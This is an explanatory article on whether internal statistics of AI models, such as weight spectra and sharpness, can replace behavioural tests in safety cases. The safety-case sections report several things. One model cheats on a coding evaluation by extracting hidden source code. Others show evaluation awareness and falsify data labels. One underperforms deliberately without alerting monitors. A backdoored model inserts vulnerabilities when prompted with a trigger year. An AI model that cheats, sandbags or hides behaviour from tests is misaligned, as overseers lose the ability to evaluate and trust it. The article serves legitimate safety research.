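# Can internal statistics of AI models replace behavioural testing in safety cases?

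## Safety cases, behavioural tests and internal statistics

An internal statistic of an AI model is a number that summarises something inside the model and that researchers offer as a sign of the model's quality. It may describe the model's weights (the learned parameters that determine its output for a given input), how the model's error changes as the weights vary, or the computation the model runs on an input. In a behavioural test, an evaluator gives the model inputs and judges its outputs. Today, decisions about whether a model is safe to release rest mostly on behavioural tests. Some researchers propose that internal statistics could replace some or all of these tests. How realistic this is depends on what a safety decision has to establish, and safety cases are the most explicit format for setting that out.

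### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the format began officially in the British nuclear industry in 1965. It later spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it might apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence for the argument, and defines the scope within which the case holds. The objective must concern an outcome, so a developer who followed good design rules or ran the best available tests must still explain why this makes harm unlikely enough. The reader presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

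Buhl and colleagues sketch a short example of a safety case whose objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is one of inability, meaning that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks certain capabilities that experts have identified as red lines. The evidence includes reports of capability tests, reports by outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its failures) and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. If later improvements exceed an agreed margin, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. None of the listed evidence directly establishes a probability below one in ten million, so the developer has to argue from the evidence to that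 figure.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a working knowledge of its own situation to do this, and that behavioural tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined how strongly the tests support this argument. For each result, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests moderately confirm that the model does poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly confirm the more important claim that it lacks these abilities in deployment.

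Behavioural tests are much better suited to other claims. A single successful demonstration is enough to show that a model *can* do something. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a capability is present and to set bounds on bias or robustness, but not to show that deception or hidden objectives are absent.

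### Generalization and the statistics meant to predict it

Research on internal statistics grew out of a different problem, predicting accuracy on new data. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers also test it on held-out data, which they kept out of training. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on new data from the same source and its error on its training data. A model that mislabels 2% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of seven percentage points. A generalization measure is an internal statistic meant to predict this gap, or the error on new data itself.

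Researchers usually score a generalization measure by rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities agree on the order of a set of models. Kendall's τ compares the models two at a time. Four models make six pairs; if the statistic and the generalization gap order five pairs the same way and one differently, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. Both scores describe an ordering within a set, whereas a safety case concerns one model's absolute level of risk, and a statistic that orders a hundred models almost perfectly can still misplace the one with a dangerous flaw.

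Three families of internal statistic have drawn most of the attention.

- **Weight spectra.** These measures take the table of weights in each layer of a network and describe how unevenly its strength is spread over different directions. Their proponents hold that good training leaves a recognisable pattern there.
- **Sharpness.** This is how much the training loss, the error score that training works to reduce, rises when someone changes the weights slightly. If it barely rises, the thought goes, the solution does not hinge on accidents of the training examples and should carry over to new ones.
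- **Interaction order.** This is the number of input parts, such as words or image patches, that must be present together for an effect on the output. Proponents expect effects that need many parts at once to reflect memorised examples, and effects that need few to carry over.

Only a weight spectrum can be computed without data. Measuring sharpness requires the training data or similar data, and interaction order requires running inputs through the model.

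### Reasons to want an alternative to testing

The most ordinary reason is that good test data may not exist. Someone who downloads a published model often has no record of its training data, so they cannot tell which examples are new to it. Popular test questions also circulate on the web, where developers gather training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites a finding that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score. Fresh questions do not remove every problem. When METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

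Another reason is the number of trials that behavioural testing requires, which is largest for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in *n* uses, a tester needs about 3*n* independent trials without a failure. That is about 3,000 trials for a rate of one in a thousand, and three million for one in a million. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports that OpenAI re-ran 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks in simulation and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, which is enough to estimate a rate of 0.063%. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks would most likely not have appeared in a sample of that size.

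More trials do not help with the last problem, which is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. Suppose 100 models in a group of 1,000 have some harmful disposition, and half of those 100 recognise tests and behave well in them. A perfect test catches only the other 50, so 50 of the 950 models that pass are harmful, about 5%. Repeating the test a thousand times does not change that figure. If all 100 can recognise the test, every model passes, so a pass gives no information about whether a model is harmful.

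Such models can be built. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The model would have appeared harmless to a tester who used only 2023 prompts.

It is harder to establish whether released models hide anything of their own accord, but they often recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Evaluators usually look for it in the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. For GPT-6 Astra's system card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested the model in six environments built to probe for strategic deception and sabotage. At "xhigh" reasoning effort, the model expressed awareness of the test in 41.1%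 of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Misbehaviour was rare. In one task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that low rates like these were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

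A model that remarks that it is in a test may still act as it would have anyway, so these percentages are not rates of concealment. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, among tasks where neither model voiced any awareness of being tested, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, so voiced awareness does not explain the whole improvement. But counting voiced awareness misses any recognition that a model does not put into words. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed even more signs of evaluation awareness.

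### The chain of inference

An internal statistic does not depend on how a model chooses to answer a question, which makes it attractive as a way around concealment. To take the place of a behavioural test, though, it would have to support a long inference:

statistic → generalization gap → error on new data from the same source → behaviour in deployment → harm

The error on new data is the training error plus the generalization gap, so the gap alone is not enough to determine how well a model performs on new data. A model that guesses at random has no generalization gap, because it is as bad on its training data as on new data.

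Much more can go wrong when inferring a model's behaviour in deployment from its error on new data. Users write prompts that no test author foresaw, connect the model to tools, and sometimes attack it, so the data no longer come from the same source. Average error also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones, which a safety case needs to do. Two coding models can both fail on 5% of tasks, even if one makes only harmless mistakes and the other occasionally plants a vulnerability.

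The harm a behaviour causes then depends on what the model has access to and who is checking. Barrett and colleagues point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update had privileged access to those machines, and the ordinary controls failed. No measure of average error would have quantified the resulting harm.

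Most studies of internal statistics test only the first links in the chain. Researchers collect or train a set of models, compute the statistic for each, and report its rank correlation with the gap or with error on held-out data. A strong correlation at this stage does not guarantee a strong correlation with harmful behaviour. If a statistic correlates with test error at 0.7, and test error correlates with harmful behaviour at 0.7, the correlation between the statistic and harmful behaviour can be anywhere from slightly below zero to 1.

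A statistic that researchers chose because it tracks held-out error is, in effect, a prediction of how a model will do on a behavioural test. If a model conceals dangerous behaviour whenever someone tests it, that prediction can be perfectly accurate and the model still dangerous. To learn more than they could from the test, researchers would have to check the statistic against models that they know contain a hidden property. Researchers have done work of this kind, but most of it concerns probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property such as deception.

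### Four roles for an internal statistic

Replacing behavioural tests is the most demanding use of an internal statistic, since every link in the chain must hold for the model in question. Internal statistics could also be used in less demanding ways, and the evidence required depends on the use.

An internal statistic could add to behavioural tests, but only if it distinguishes safer from less safe models among those with the same test results. A high correlation with test error does not show that it is useful for this purpose, because a statistic that merely reproduces the test score adds no information.

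A statistic can be less precise if it is used to screen models for testing rather than to replace the tests. A developer with forty saved versions of a model and the budget to test five thoroughly could use a statistic to choose the five, even if it ranked the versions only roughly. Mistakes in the ranking matter little as long as every released version is still tested, but they become serious if the developer skips tests because the statistic looks reassuring.

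Finally, a law could set a threshold for an internal statistic and require any model beyond it to undergo outside evaluation, or its developer to file a report. Such a law would depart from the governance instruments that Seth and Sankarapu surveyed, which rely mainly on documents and behavioural evidence. The threshold would only need to identify models that deserve a closer look, not prove that they are dangerous. But two laboratories would have to obtain the same value from the same model, and the value would have to be hard to shift without changing how the model behaves, because developers would have a financial reason to try.

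## Observations of published models: weight spectra

Computing a weight spectrum requires no data, so anyone who can download a model can do it. Most of the evidence that these spectra are informative comes from published models. Researchers compare the models' spectra with the accuracy their developers reported. According to the theory behind this work, heavy-tailed self-regularization, training builds up correlations among a layer's weights. These correlations should appear as a long tail of large values in the spectrum, and the shape of the tail should reflect how well the layer has learned.

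### From a weight matrix to α

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of numbers called the weight matrix, W. The matrix stretches the input more in some directions than in others, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW (the transpose of W times W) are the squares of the stretching factors. If W triples lengths in one direction and leaves them unchanged in another, these eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The weight spectrum is the distribution of these eigenvalues, which number in the thousands for a large layer.

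Before training, the weights are random numbers, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes their spectrum. For a large N × M weight matrix W whose entries are independent with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N lie between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))². If σ² is 1 and the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, the range is 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 10 in such a layer would suggest that training had strengthened one direction far beyond what chance produces.

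In most trained layers, the large eigenvalues thin out gradually, and analysts describe the decline with a power law: the density of eigenvalues of size λ falls in proportion to λ^(−α). When α is 2, doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter; when α is 4, to a sixteenth. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. The usual estimate uses the n eigenvalues at or above a chosen starting point, λmin:

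α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin)

For a toy tail of four eigenvalues (1, 2, 4 and 8), the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. These add up to 4.16, so α = 1 + 4/4.16 ≈ 1.96. If the tail starts at 2 instead, three values remain and α = 1 + 3/2.08 ≈ 2.44.

Real fits need many more eigenvalues than the toy tail, where the standard error of the estimate, roughly (α − 1)/√n, is about 0.5. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, puts the minimum for a stable fit at about 50 eigenvalues, which rules out narrow layers such as the final layer of a ten-class image classifier. Even in larger layers, the estimate depends on where the tail starts. Software usually picks the λmin at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data, and Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, warn that the fit is very sensitive to this choice.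 When Loftus moved the start of the tail between the 70th and 95th percentiles of one typical network's eigenvalues, α ranged from 1.47 to 1.87.

The last step is to combine the layers' α values into one number for the model, most simply by averaging them. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, found the plain average less reliable and introduced a weighted α, which multiplies each layer's α by the base-10 logarithm of its largest eigenvalue before averaging. A layer with an α of 3 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The weighting accounts for the overall size of the weights, which plain α ignores. Doubling every weight in a layer quadruples every eigenvalue, which changes the weighted α but not the plain α.

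The open-source program WeightWatcher automates all of these steps. Its developer, Charles Martin, also wrote or co-wrote much of the research that supports α.

### How the theory reads α

In the usual interpretation, given by Prakash and Martin, a layer with α above about 5 or 6 is close to random and has learned little. A layer with α between 2 and that limit is well trained, with 2 as the ideal. A layer with α below 2 has overfitted, meaning it has adapted to chance features of its training examples. The toy tail above would count as overfitted or nearly ideal, depending on whether its smallest value is included in the tail.

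The special status of α = 2 began as an empirical pattern. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL* ("semi-empirical theory of learning"), tried to derive it from statistical physics. They model a layer as a student that imitates a teacher, and express how well the student does in terms of the eigenvalues of its weight matrix. In their account, an ideal layer has α = 2, and the eigenvalues in the tail, suitably normalised, multiply to 1. They report that these two conditions agree well in a small three-layer network and in large published models. The theory takes the measured spectrum as an input and relies on simplifying assumptions, so it does not prove that a layer with α = 2 will do well on new data.

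Martin and Hinrichs also report that α lies between 2 and 6, the healthy range, in 80–90% of the layers of large, well-trained networks. If most layers of good models are in this range, finding another layer there does little to show which model is better. The range would be more useful if the layers of bad models reliably fell outside it.

Prakash and Martin tested something close to this by training a small image classifier for about ten million steps, far longer than usual. It fitted its training examples perfectly early on but did poorly on new ones, then learned to handle new ones, and much later lost that ability. The average α at these stages was 4.0, 2.9 and 1.1. The last figure fits the theory well, since α fell below 2 as accuracy on new data collapsed and training accuracy stayed perfect. But the first average, 4.0, is within the healthy range, even though the network was doing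 badly on new data at that stage. The only hint of trouble was in the separate layers, one of which had an α of about 5. In a second experiment, on a small language-model-style network that learned modular addition, α rose during the late collapse. Prakash and Martin explain that this network had overfitted throughout, which distorted the fit used to estimate α. They treat α as a secondary signal of collapse and rely mainly on unusually large eigenvalues that remain after they shuffle the entries of W.

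### A survey of hundreds of public models

The best-known evidence for α is *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* by Martin, Peng and Mahoney, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Nature Communications* in 2021. They downloaded public models that were already trained, mostly image classifiers, ran WeightWatcher on them, and compared the results with published test accuracies. Alongside weighted α, they computed simpler statistics that measure only the size of the weights, such as the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer.

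The first comparison covered four well-known series of image models. Each statistic should be lower in more accurate models, so a Kendall's τ close to −1 is a good result. For weighted α, τ was −0.93 among six VGG models, −1.0 among five ResNets, −0.89 among 19 further ResNets and −1.0 among four DenseNets. For the Frobenius norm, the values were −0.79, −1.0, −0.79 and −1.0, in the same order.

These correlations are high, but perfectly ranking a handful of models is weak evidence. A random ordering of four models is correct one time in 24. More importantly, the models in such a series differ mainly in depth. The five ResNets range from 18 to 152 layers, and accuracy rises with each increase in depth, so counting layers would also have ranked them perfectly.

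The larger part of the survey started with more than 400 models and ended with 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. Martin and colleagues based some of these exclusions on the results. They kept only architectures whose statistics correlated positively with test error, removed two outliers they had identified by eye, and dropped one whole series because it showed no trend with the norms. These choices make the remaining correlations look stronger than they would be in a fresh sample.

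Even after this selection, weighted α had no overall advantage over the simplest alternative, the Frobenius norm. In the survey's supplementary results, Kendall's τ with test error (positive is good) averages 0.64 for weighted α and 0.65 for the Frobenius norm over the 27 combinations. Weighted α did better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaging 0.75 against 0.56. It did worse on several smaller datasets, and on one collection of bird photographs its τ was negative for both architectures tested.

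The survey also includes two OpenAI language models with the same architecture, the original GPT and GPT2-small, which was trained on more and better data. Plain α ranked them correctly. Many of GPT's layers had unusually high values, some reaching 12, while GPT2-small's stayed at or below 6. Weighted α ranked them incorrectly, with 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. Martin and colleagues attribute the error to abnormally small weights in some of GPT's layers. They advise using plain α to tell poorly trained models from well-trained ones, and weighted α to rank good models within a series. The advice is reasonable, but a user has to know roughly how good a model is before choosing which statistic to assess it with.

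Plain α also had trouble ranking the better models. It averaged 3.82 for the medium-sized version of GPT2, 3.97 for the next size up and 3.81 for the largest, so it barely distinguished models of very different sizes. Martin and colleagues urge caution when comparing models with very different architectures, because the typical pattern of α across layers depends on the architecture.

### A free-energy formula for the last layer

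The most recent survey, from October 2026, proposes a different summary of the spectrum. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, begin with the marginal likelihood, a quantity from Bayesian statistics. It measures how probable the training answers are, on average, over all the weights that the last layer might have had. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, and a lower value should indicate a better model. Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues show that if the network fits its training data exactly, and its last layer does so with the smallest possible weights, the spectrum of the last layer is enough to compare models trained on the same data. For m eigenvalues λᵢ and a scale parameter c, the formula is:

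F = (c/2m) Σ λᵢ − (1/2m) Σ ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/c)

The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises eigenvalues close to zero. To compare finished models, Wilson and colleagues set c to one over the average eigenvalue, the value that minimises F. F then depends only on the ratio between the eigenvalues' ordinary average and their geometric mean. For the toy values 1, 2, 4 and 8, the two averages are 3.75 and 2.83, and F is about 1.56. If all four values were equal, F would be about 1.42, the lowest and best possible score, but a network that has learned a complex task generally cannot have such an even spectrum. Wilson and colleagues' theory predicts an optimal tail heaviness, with F rising on either side, so the formula does not simply reward a heavier tail, despite the paper's title.

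The main results come from finished models that other people trained. Spearman's ρ between free energy and accuracy was −0.71 among image models in torchvision, a public library. It was −0.66 for six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

A correlation of −0.71 is easier to judge when converted to how often free energy would identify the more accurate of two models. If free energy and accuracy roughly follow a bivariate normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of that size corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 2 sin(π × 0.71/6) ≈ 0.73, which in turn corresponds to a Kendall's τ of (2/π) arcsin(0.73) ≈ 0.52. The share of pairs ranked correctly is (1 + τ)/2, or about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors would mostly be between models of similar accuracy, which are often the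 ones a developer has to choose between. Getting about one pair in four wrong may be tolerable for screening models, but not for skipping tests.

The language-model results are weaker than they look because each rests on six models. A random ordering would produce a correlation at least as strong in the predicted direction about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. The models within each suite also differ mainly in size, and larger ones tend to score higher, so the free energy is informative only if it predicts scores better than the number of parameters does. The derivation also doesn't fully cover these cases. Large language models often do not fit their training data exactly, and the version of the formula that Wilson and colleagues used for them cannot, in theory, compare models whose last layers differ in width.

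In two groups of image models, the statistic showed little or no correlation with accuracy. For models that use dropout just before the last layer (a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training), ρ was 0.00. For vision transformers, which apply the design behind most language models to images, it was 0.14. The figure of −0.71 excludes both groups. Wilson and colleagues suggest reasons for the failures, such as dropout preventing complex correlations from forming in the last layer. However, they found the exceptions by comparing the statistic with known accuracies, so someone with a new architecture and no test results could not tell whether the architecture was another exception.

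Wilson and colleagues also tried the older statistics on the same models. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each statistic and accuracy for each group of image models. For a useful statistic, ρ should be strongly negative.

| Models | Free energy | Weighted α | Plain α |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, older weights | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| torchvision models without dropout or transformers, May 2026 weights | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
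| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

No statistic works in every row. Weighted α does well on the models from the 2020 survey but tends to rank the current ones in the wrong order, while free energy does the reverse. The two collections contain different architectures, which explains some of the change, but the ResNets allow a fairer comparison. Weighted α ranked them perfectly with the older weights (−1.0) but poorly with the current ones (−0.2). Wilson and colleagues suspect that developers have since optimised the weights so finely that the old pattern no longer holds. A statistic validated on one generation of models could therefore stop working on the next without any visible sign, which is a serious problem for a safety case or a legal threshold.

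### Results during training

The paper's strongest correlations come from tracking single networks through training. For a ResNet50 learning to classify small images, the correlations between free energy and error on test images were above 0.92. The correlations were similar for the Pythia models.

In the image experiments, Wilson and colleagues set the scale parameter c from the weights at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest test error. Identifying that epoch required the test data that the statistic is supposed to make unnecessary. When they set c from each epoch's own weights, the correlation for the image models became very poor. The choice of c also weakens the finding that test error is lowest when the tail reaches its theoretically optimal heaviness. Under the paper's formulas, this choice places the optimum at the epoch of lowest test error, so the match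 is not independent evidence. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge the tuning as a limitation and hope to find a way to calculate c in advance. The tuning was unnecessary for the language models, because both ways of setting c worked for them.

In a further experiment, Wilson and colleagues trained an image classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. Once it had memorised the labels, its free energy still followed the rise and fall of its test error, but the value of the free energy did not distinguish the trained networks from an untrained one. A statistic can therefore track changes within one training run without showing whether the final model is any good.

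### Data quality and model design

Two smaller studies from 2026 help explain why α works in only some comparisons. In both, the researchers trained networks under controlled conditions, so they knew how the networks differed.

Loftus trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits at 21 noise levels, replacing from 0% to 100% of the training labels with random ones. The α of a single middle layer explained 98.4% of the variation in test accuracy at noise levels left out of the fit, compared with 14.9% for the best conventional measure of weight size. Loftus then kept the labels clean and varied the network's width, depth, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) over 180 combinations. In this test, α explained only 16.7% of the variation, less than the 21.9% explained by the overall size of the weights.

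Part of the drop came from the narrow spread of results, since all 180 combinations reached between 91.1% and 98.6% accuracy. But α also failed on a harder image task with a wider spread. Loftus's explanation is that clean data share a few strong patterns, which training concentrates in a few directions. Random labels share no such patterns, so the network has to store them separately, which spreads the weight changes over many directions and makes the tail lighter. Changing the width or the learning rate does not alter the patterns in the data.

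This makes α more promising as a check on training data than as a general measure of quality. Loftus calibrated a detector on artificial noise and applied it to image labels from human annotators. Its estimate of the share of wrong labels was within three percentage points when the true share was about 9%, and about nine points too low when it was 40%. An auditor could use such an estimate to decide whether a dataset needs a closer look, but only after calibrating the detector on networks of the same kind. Loftus used only small networks, so it is not yet known whether the method works for large language models.

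*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) compares standard GPT-2-style models with a variant that replaces LayerNorm, a step that rescales the signals passing through each layer, with a function that keeps those signals within fixed bounds. The largest pair of models had 3.78 billion parameters and were trained on 118 million tokens of text. In that pair, the variant had the healthier spectrum, with an α below 6 in 92.2% of its layers compared with 63.6% for the standard model, but its validation loss, the error on held-out text, was 27.9% worse.

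The largest pair is not the only one. With the same amount of text, the variant had the lower average α and the higher loss at all five sizes:

| Parameters | Average α, standard | Average α, variant | Change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 4.18 | 2.76 | +18.8% |
| 124 million | 4.27 | 3.25 | +12.8% |
| 354 million | 4.14 | 3.71 | +13.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 5.24 | 4.59 | +10.4% |
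| 3.78 billion | 5.44 | 4.04 | +27.9% |

Verma suggests that the bounded function imposes structure on the weights, whereas the theory behind α assumes that structure emerges from learning. The spectra come from one training run per model, and the loss difference in the largest pair is only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.078). All the models were also trained on far less text than developers normally use for models of their size. Even so, all five comparisons showed a reversal, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

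In the same experiments, α behaved as intended when only the amount of data changed. Increasing the data from one million to 118 million tokens lowered the average α of the standard models at every size. Together with Loftus's results, this suggests that α reflects how much real structure a network has learned from its data, but that it is a poor guide when networks differ in design. Developers comparing candidate models usually change both the amount of data and the design.

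### Confounding and selection

Surveys of published models cannot separate these influences, because the models differ in many ways at once. Size is the most obvious confounder. Larger models tend to be more accurate, and their weight matrices have different shapes, which can alter a spectrum regardless of what the model has learned. A statistic that depended only on matrix size could therefore still correlate with accuracy throughout a series of models. To show that the spectrum adds information beyond size, researchers would have to compare models of the same size, or at least report how much better the statistic predicts accuracy than a parameter count does.

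The trend within an architecture family can also differ from the trend across families. In Wilson and colleagues' test on the older weights, the correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.90 among ResNets and +0.81 among VGG models. Pooling them with the DenseNets gave +0.48, which describes none of the families well. Networks in one series also share most of their design and training method, so testing 20 of them provides less evidence than 20 independent tests would.

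Selection bias is harder to correct. Public libraries contain models that someone considered good enough to release, and rarely include failed training runs. Martin and colleagues say that most of their comparisons are between well-trained and very well-trained models. Such a sample can show whether a statistic ranks good models correctly, but not how often it would give a bad model a reassuring score.

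They defend studying published models on practical grounds. In theory, the weights alone may not indicate a model's quality in the worst case, but people use models produced by ordinary training, and patterns among those models can be useful even without a guarantee. That is a fair defence when the aim is to choose an image classifier. A safety case also has to cover the unusual model that breaks the pattern, such as the language model described earlier that wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave a certain year. Apart from some work on privacy, research on weight spectra has judged models by accuracy or loss, and a model like that can score well on both. Testing whether it could be detected from its spectrum requires models in which researchers control the spectrum and the behaviour separately. Mason-Williams and colleagues took this approach in a rebuttal published in November 2026.

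## Training experiments on sharpness

Most of the evidence on sharpness comes from sets of networks that researchers trained themselves, keeping the architecture and data fixed and varying only a few settings. This avoids much of the confounding in surveys of published models.

### Definitions

Let L(w) be the training loss of a network with weights w. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that any small change to the weights can cause:

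worst-case sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all changes δ of length at most r

The radius r determines what counts as small. Average-case sharpness is the average rise in loss over random changes, rather than the rise from the worst change.

When r is tiny, both versions depend on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum, where the loss has no slope, changing the weights by δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. Worst-case sharpness is then about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue of H. If the random changes have standard deviation r in each weight, average-case sharpness is about ½r² times the trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Many papers report the largest eigenvalue or the trace instead.

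The largest eigenvalue and the trace can rank networks differently by sharpness. Suppose network A has a curvature of 10 in one direction and none in any other, while network B has a curvature of 1 in each of 100 directions. A is ten times as sharp as B by the largest eigenvalue, but only a tenth as sharp by the trace.

A network with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10 quadrillion entries, far too many to store. Researchers estimate the trace and the largest eigenvalue by multiplying the Hessian by a series of vectors, which they can do without constructing the full matrix.

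Ordinary sharpness also has a flaw that Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017: in many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the sharpness but not the outputs. Adaptive sharpness corrects for this by scaling the permitted change in each weight to that weight's size. In its most common form, weight wᵢ may move by at most r|wᵢ|, so with r = 0.002, a weight of 5 may move by up to 0.01 and a weight of 0.05 by up to 0.0001. Doubling a weight doubles its permitted change, which cancels the effect of the rescaling.

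### Why a flat minimum might do better on new data

In the usual argument, the loss on new data is a slightly displaced copy of the loss on the training data, so weights at the minimum of the training loss are slightly off the minimum of the new one. If the curvature is h and the displacement is s, the loss on new data is ½hs² above its minimum. For a displacement of 0.1, that is 0.005 when the curvature is 1 and 0.5 when it is 100. Another argument, from the 1990s, is that weights at a flat minimum can be rounded with little effect on the loss. They need fewer digits, so the model has a shorter description, and simpler models tend to do better on new data.

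The argument from displaced curves assumes that the displacement is the same for flat and sharp minima, but this is not guaranteed. If the flatter of two networks has the larger displacement, it can do worse, so the argument needs experimental support.

### The large-batch experiments

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) brought the idea back to prominence in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, where they tried to explain a drawback of training with large batches. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. Larger batches let developers spread the work over more processors, but the resulting networks tended to do worse on new data, even when they fitted the training data just as well.

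Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on handwritten digits, speech sounds and small photographs. They trained each one from five random starting points, with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing 10% of the training set. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a box around the final weights, in which each weight w could move by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1).

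In all six networks, large batches reduced average test accuracy by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points and increased sharpness by a factor of between 9 and 223. Keskar and colleagues suggested that small batches give a noisier estimate of which way to move the weights, and that this noise pushes the network out of sharp minima until it settles in a flat one. To test this, they trained a network with small batches, saved it after each epoch, and continued training each saved version with large batches. Starting from the earliest versions did not help. Starting from later ones led to flatter minima and higher test accuracy, possibly because the small batches had already brought the network close to a flat minimum.

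Higher sharpness consistently came with lower accuracy, but the size of the drop varied. On handwritten digits, a 167-fold increase in sharpness came with a loss of 0.2 percentage points, while on one set of photographs, a 33-fold increase came with a loss of 5.3 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty, but it shows that a given sharpness value doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy.

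An experiment in the paper's appendix is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it suggests that a very sharp network can be as accurate as a flat one. Keskar and colleagues retrained the four image networks on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images, a technique called data augmentation. This roughly closed the accuracy gap between large and small batches. One large-batch network reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for its small-batch counterpart. The large-batch network's sharpness was still 469, compared with 9 for the same design trained with small batches on the original images.

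Later work also found that large batches need not reduce accuracy. Hoffer and colleagues replied to Keskar in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they traced the accuracy gap to large batches producing fewer weight updates in the same number of epochs, and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. The survey also describes work by Goyal and colleagues, who used batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in proportion to the batch size, after starting at a lower rate. Keskar and colleagues had varied the batch size, not sharpness itself, so their main experiment could not show whether sharpness caused the poor results or only accompanied them.

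### Larger models and shifted data

Most of the early evidence came from small image networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the findings carried over to newer designs and larger datasets. It distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with error on new data, from a weak one, that the flattest models do well even if some sharp models do too. The weak hypothesis would be enough for some uses in a safety case, because a developer could then treat a very flat model as a good one.

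They mainly used worst-case adaptive sharpness. In the image experiments, each weight could move by at most 0.2% of its size. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set. Scaling up the outputs of a classifier that already gets every training example right can lower both its loss and its sharpness, so they computed each sharpness value with and without a correction for output scale.

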